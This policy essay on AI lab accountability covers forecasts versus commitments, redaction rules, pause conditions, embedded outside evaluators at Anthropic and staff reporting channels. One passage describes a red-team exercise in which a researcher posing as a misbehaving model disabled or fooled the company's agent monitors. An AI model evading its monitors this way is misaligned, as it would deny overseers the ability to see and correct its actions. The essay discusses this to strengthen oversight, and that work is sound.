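Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's 2026 policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The company now calls its roadmap targets public goals rather than hard commitments, though, as Williams and Freund note, it concedes that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. The complaint was fair, because people can't plan around a promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep. But if a company faces the same anger for missing an ambitious target as for abandoning a firm commitment,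 it has little reason to publish either.

Outsiders could check a lab's plan more easily if it separated commitments from forecasts. Even one violation of a commitment, such as never releasing a model before a certain test, is serious. Analysts should judge forecasts by how often they come true, and criticize a lab for missing half of the goals it gave an 80 percent chance, but not for missing a fifth. American securities law makes a similar distinction by giving established public companies some protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, though not in an initial public offering. Lawmakers could protect honest safety forecasts in the same way while continuing to fine companies for false statements about what they have already done. Safety indices could give no credit for goals without a date or a test.

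### A published rule for what stays secret

A lab can't publish everything, but it can publish its rule for deciding what to withhold. Anthropic's policy lists four main grounds for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. For example, the table of contents in its February report lists an appendix that the company redacted completely. This is frustrating, but readers at least know that the appendix exists.

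Intellectual property is the broadest of the four grounds, since a company could apply it to almost anything about its models. In its first pilot report, Anthropic (2025) set a stricter standard by redacting commercially sensitive text only if the public benefit of publishing it didn't justify the loss. It also showed the redacted text to METR and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR also received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions in the public version. Outsiders who can't read a redacted passage can at least learn whether a reviewer who has read it thinks it changes the conclusion.

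No lab applies a comparable rule to its research papers. A lab could list the kinds of safety research it will not publish, and report each year how many finished projects it withheld and why. A statement such as "Eleven projects withheld, eight of them because they describe ways around our safeguards" would help an analyst a great deal with almost no benefit to an attacker. In small or sensitive areas, even a count could be a clue, for instance if it rose from zero to one just after a lab tested a new model's knowledge of viruses. The lab could avoid most of this risk by merging such areas into a larger category or delaying the figures by a year.

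### When the lab would give up its plan

Outsiders can't easily test a plan if the lab never says what would make it stop. Anthropic's policy contains one fairly clear condition. If the company has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

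This promise rules something out, so it passes the second test in principle. But Anthropic itself decides whether its model is highly capable, whether the evidence about its rivals is clear, and whether its argument is strong. To accuse it of breaking the promise, an outsider would have to dispute all three judgments without seeing the evidence.

A more useful condition would name an observation, a limit, a person who decides and a consequence. For example, a lab could have outsiders build ten models with hidden flaws and have its own auditors look for them. If the auditors missed the flaws in more than two of the ten, the lab would not use its next model for unsupervised research until the auditors had passed a new round. These numbers are illustrative. Anyone could tell whether the lab had kept its word, provided the outsiders were free to publish the result.

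Mowshowitz doubts that labs would obey such rules. He expects a lab to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed the threshold if it stays below but is obviously dangerous. If he is right, written limits matter less than the judgment of whoever is in charge. But a lab that rewrote a published limit would have to do so publicly and give its reasons, and outsiders would learn something about its actual strategy from the timing.

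Conditions that refer to competitors raise the antitrust problem again. A lab's promise to pause if its three rivals do could look like an invitation to restrict output together, even if the motive is safety, whereas a promise to pause if its own audit fails is a decision about its own product. Labs that want a joint pause would take less legal risk by asking a government to require it.

### Evaluators inside the company

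Some facts can't safely be public in any form, and for those the third test depends on people with access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

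The terms of outside review were weaker in August than in November. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the August report's misalignment argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For the November review of automated R&D, METR received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended on what was missing. The November review deserves more weight because the evaluators had much more evidence.

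In an earlier exercise, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's progress report (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors as the researcher did. This access produced findings that no one could have gotten from a paper and that are far more informative than a statement that the company monitors its agents. They also explain why training that distorts a model's written reasoning is so worrying.

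Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. METR is small, and six evaluators in a company of 5,000 to 5,500 people is about one for every 900 employees.

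The complaint about authority is the strongest of these. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. The complaint about independence is less convincing when applied to METR's conduct, since METR has twice publicly disputed Anthropic's conclusions on automated R&D. Still, social ties could affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and outsiders wouldn't notice. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but it doesn't cover friendships.

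Several evaluators would be better than one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the risk from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. A shared assessment lets readers compare companies by one standard. It also gives each lab less influence, because an evaluator with four clients risks less by upsetting one. The evaluator must keep each lab's secrets from the others, but auditors and banking supervisors have long had to do the same.

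Anthropic wrote in a statement about its donation to the advocacy group Public First Action that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims. A law could guarantee evaluators access, fund them through a levy on all large developers, and let them publish their conclusions without a company's consent. Companies could still keep model designs and weights secret, since an evaluator can report that a lab broke a rule without describing the model.

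### Safe ways for staff to speak

Evaluators can't follow everything in a company of thousands, so they need employees to tell them where to look. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to keep those who use it informed. Anthropic's policy also lets staff choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer in charge of the policy. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports. The company promises to protect staff who report from retaliation, and that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

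At least 200 employees see the complete risk report, and all staff with ordinary clearance see a version with few redactions. That gives many people the chance to notice a false statement in the public version. But they report their concerns to managers and directors, and the policy says only that Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious violation. An outsider who hears of no complaints can't tell whether staff made none or the company kept them private.

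Each year, a lab could publish how many reports employees made about its safety policy, how many it confirmed, and how many it resolved. A low count could mean either good conduct or staff who are afraid to report, so it would help to include the results of an anonymous survey on whether employees feel safe reporting problems. A lab with only one or two reports a year should combine several years, or colleagues may guess who made them.

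Companies reasonably fear that people will use safety as an excuse to leak secrets, and OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Embedded evaluators already have access to confidential material and are bound to protect it, so an employee could show them a worrying test result without sending anything outside the company. For this to work, the lab would have to promise in writing not to punish anyone for talking to the evaluators, and let the evaluators publish their conclusions.
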